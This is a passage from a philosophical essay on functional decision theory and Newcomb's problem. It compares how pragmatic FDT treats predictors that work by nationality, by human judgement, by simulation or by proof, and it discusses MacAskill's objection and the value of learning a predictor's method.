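3. For each one, she finds the best policy on the assumption that her choice also settles what the equivalent process does. She weights the result by the probability that the equivalence is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT expects.
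4. If any of these policies beats the CDT option, she adopts the best one. If none does, she follows CDT.

Two processes are equivalent in this sense if you can turn one into the other by relabelling. Let *f* be your procedure, which takes situations to acts, and let *g* be the other process. They are equivalent if there is a reversible translation φ such that

*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

for every situation *x* that matters. The two calculators are equivalent because you can translate between them by adding or removing minus signs. It doesn't matter what the foreign one's makers meant by the sign. The match can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond to a very low offer in the same way and have nothing else in common.

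You must also be able to find, check and exploit the equivalence. The easiest cases are exact copies and identical code on different machines. Showing that two differently written programs always give the same answer takes more work. If you can't see inside a process, you can test it on many different inputs and try hard to find one where its output differs from yours. A match with the US economy would be no use unless you knew how to translate your choices into economic events and how to profit from them, and nobody has proposed a plausible translation.

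Suppose you are 90% sure a predictor is running your procedure, and that if she isn't, the box is equally likely to be full or empty. One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $950,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $501,000 = $51,000, assuming the copy would also take both boxes if you did.

The four steps need that assumption about two-boxing because CDT holds the contents of the box fixed. If you already expect to take one box from a perfect runner, you also expect the box to be full, so CDT values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. The equivalence would then appear to gain you nothing, and you would go back to taking both boxes. To avoid this, you have to apply the equivalence to both options before you compare them.

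### From two boxes to one and back

Pragmatic FDT accepts that the recommendation changes as predictors become more sophisticated. It changes twice:

| Predictor | What her forecast follows | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | Where you come from | Two boxes |
| Shrewd human with a good gut sense | Your character and, to some extent, your decision | Usually two boxes |
| Full simulator | What your procedure returns | One box |
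| Full simulator facing someone who can tell when she is simulated | What your procedure returns in the simulation | One box if simulated, two if real |

In the first case, your decision can't affect the prediction because it has no effect on your nationality. Even if Scots usually take one box because they follow something like FDT, a predictor who goes only by nationality will still predict one box for a Scot who takes both. Scots who realise this can collect $1,001,000 each. (If enough of them did so, her predictions would no longer be accurate, so the statistics must come from people who don't know her method or don't reason this way.) An Englishman could do well by faking a Scottish accent if the predictor was easy to fool, but her prediction would then depend on his accent, so he could still take both boxes.

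With the shrewd human, you would like to take one box if she is perceptive enough to tell that you will, and two otherwise, but you usually can't convey this to her. Pragmatic FDT is supposed to recommend two-boxing in most such cases, but it is hard to see how it could at Newcomb's usual stakes. If there is even a 1% chance that her forecast depends on your decision, one-boxing has an expected gain over two-boxing of 0.01 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $9,000. Two-boxing is justified only if you are more than 99.9% sure that she is responding only to things like your manner and reputation, which would have been the same whatever you decided.

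The second change, at the top of the series, has a different explanation. Someone who can reliably tell when she is in a simulation takes one box there and two in real life, so the simulator predicts her wrongly and she receives $1,001,000. Cooper and colleagues explain how to extend their framework to cases like this, using a policy that specifies what you would do after each possible observation. You ask how the forecast varies with what you would do after one observation, holding the rest of the policy fixed. Here the forecast varies with what you would do on seeing the simulated room, but not with what you would do on seeing the real one.

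A prover doesn't have this weakness, because she can prove what your procedure returns when you see the real room, without building a convincing imitation of it. The same sharp-eyed chooser should therefore take one box if the predictor is a prover, but both boxes in the real room if the predictor is a simulator. This is the reverse of Clara's policy, and the reasoning doesn't depend on uncertainty about whether you are a copy.

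### Does this answer MacAskill?

Pragmatic FDT handles the calculators fairly well, since it doesn't need one correct interpretation of the minus sign. But relabelling is too easy to show by itself that a predictor depends on your decision. In a single game you face one situation and perform one act. If you carry the gene and take both boxes, we can get a perfect match by translating "takes both boxes" as "carries the gene". The match would also have to hold if you had decided differently.

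Pragmatic FDT doesn't count the gene as depending on the decision, because for that we would have to see the gene change with the decision. But across the population, people who decide differently nearly always have different genes. The relevant comparison is within one person, and we never see her gene change when she changes her mind. To know that this is the relevant comparison, we already need some idea of what it is to change a decision while leaving its background alone. MacAskill complained that FDT had no account of this, and pragmatic FDT doesn't supply one either.

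We can test whether a prediction depends on the decision itself, much as doctors test whether a drug works without first settling the philosophy of causation. Suppose we take 1,000 carriers of a gene associated with two-boxing and randomly assign about half of them, by coin toss, to a very persuasive course in favour of one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecasts. A predictor who simulates the carriers will forecast one-boxing more often for those assigned to the course, while one who reads only the gene will forecast two-boxing for everybody. However, a profiler with access to attendance records might also respond to the course, so we would have to check whether she could distinguish students who were persuaded from those who attended but were not.

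The stricter the test, the more of a problem the gradual series remains. If an equivalence counts only once you have confirmed it, the recommendation can jump when you confirm it. If you weight the equivalence by its probability, as the third step requires, the jump does no harm, but you may end up one-boxing because of equivalences you have hardly checked. Two equally careful people can also reach different decisions because only one can follow the prover's algebra. Pragmatic FDT accepts this difference as legitimate. MacAskill, who wants to know which act is right, could reasonably regard that as an answer to a different question.

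### Method as evidence

A narrower form of method-independence still holds. If two predictors have the same dependence function on the functional reading and offer the same payoffs, including whatever happens to any copies, a functional decision theorist has no reason to care how they make their forecasts. But she has good reason to find out, because a predictor's method is evidence about its dependence function. The predictor's accuracy alone isn't enough to identify that function, since the gene reader's record may be as good as the runner's.

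Suppose you accept FDT and know only that the predictor is right 99.9% of the time. If you think she is equally likely to be a runner or a gene reader, you should take one box. If you could find out which she was, you would take both boxes from the gene reader and gain an extra $1,000, so the information is worth 1/2 × $1,000 = $500 to you. If you knew instead that she was either a runner or an equally accurate prover whose forecast depended on your decision in the same way, you would pay nothing to find out which.
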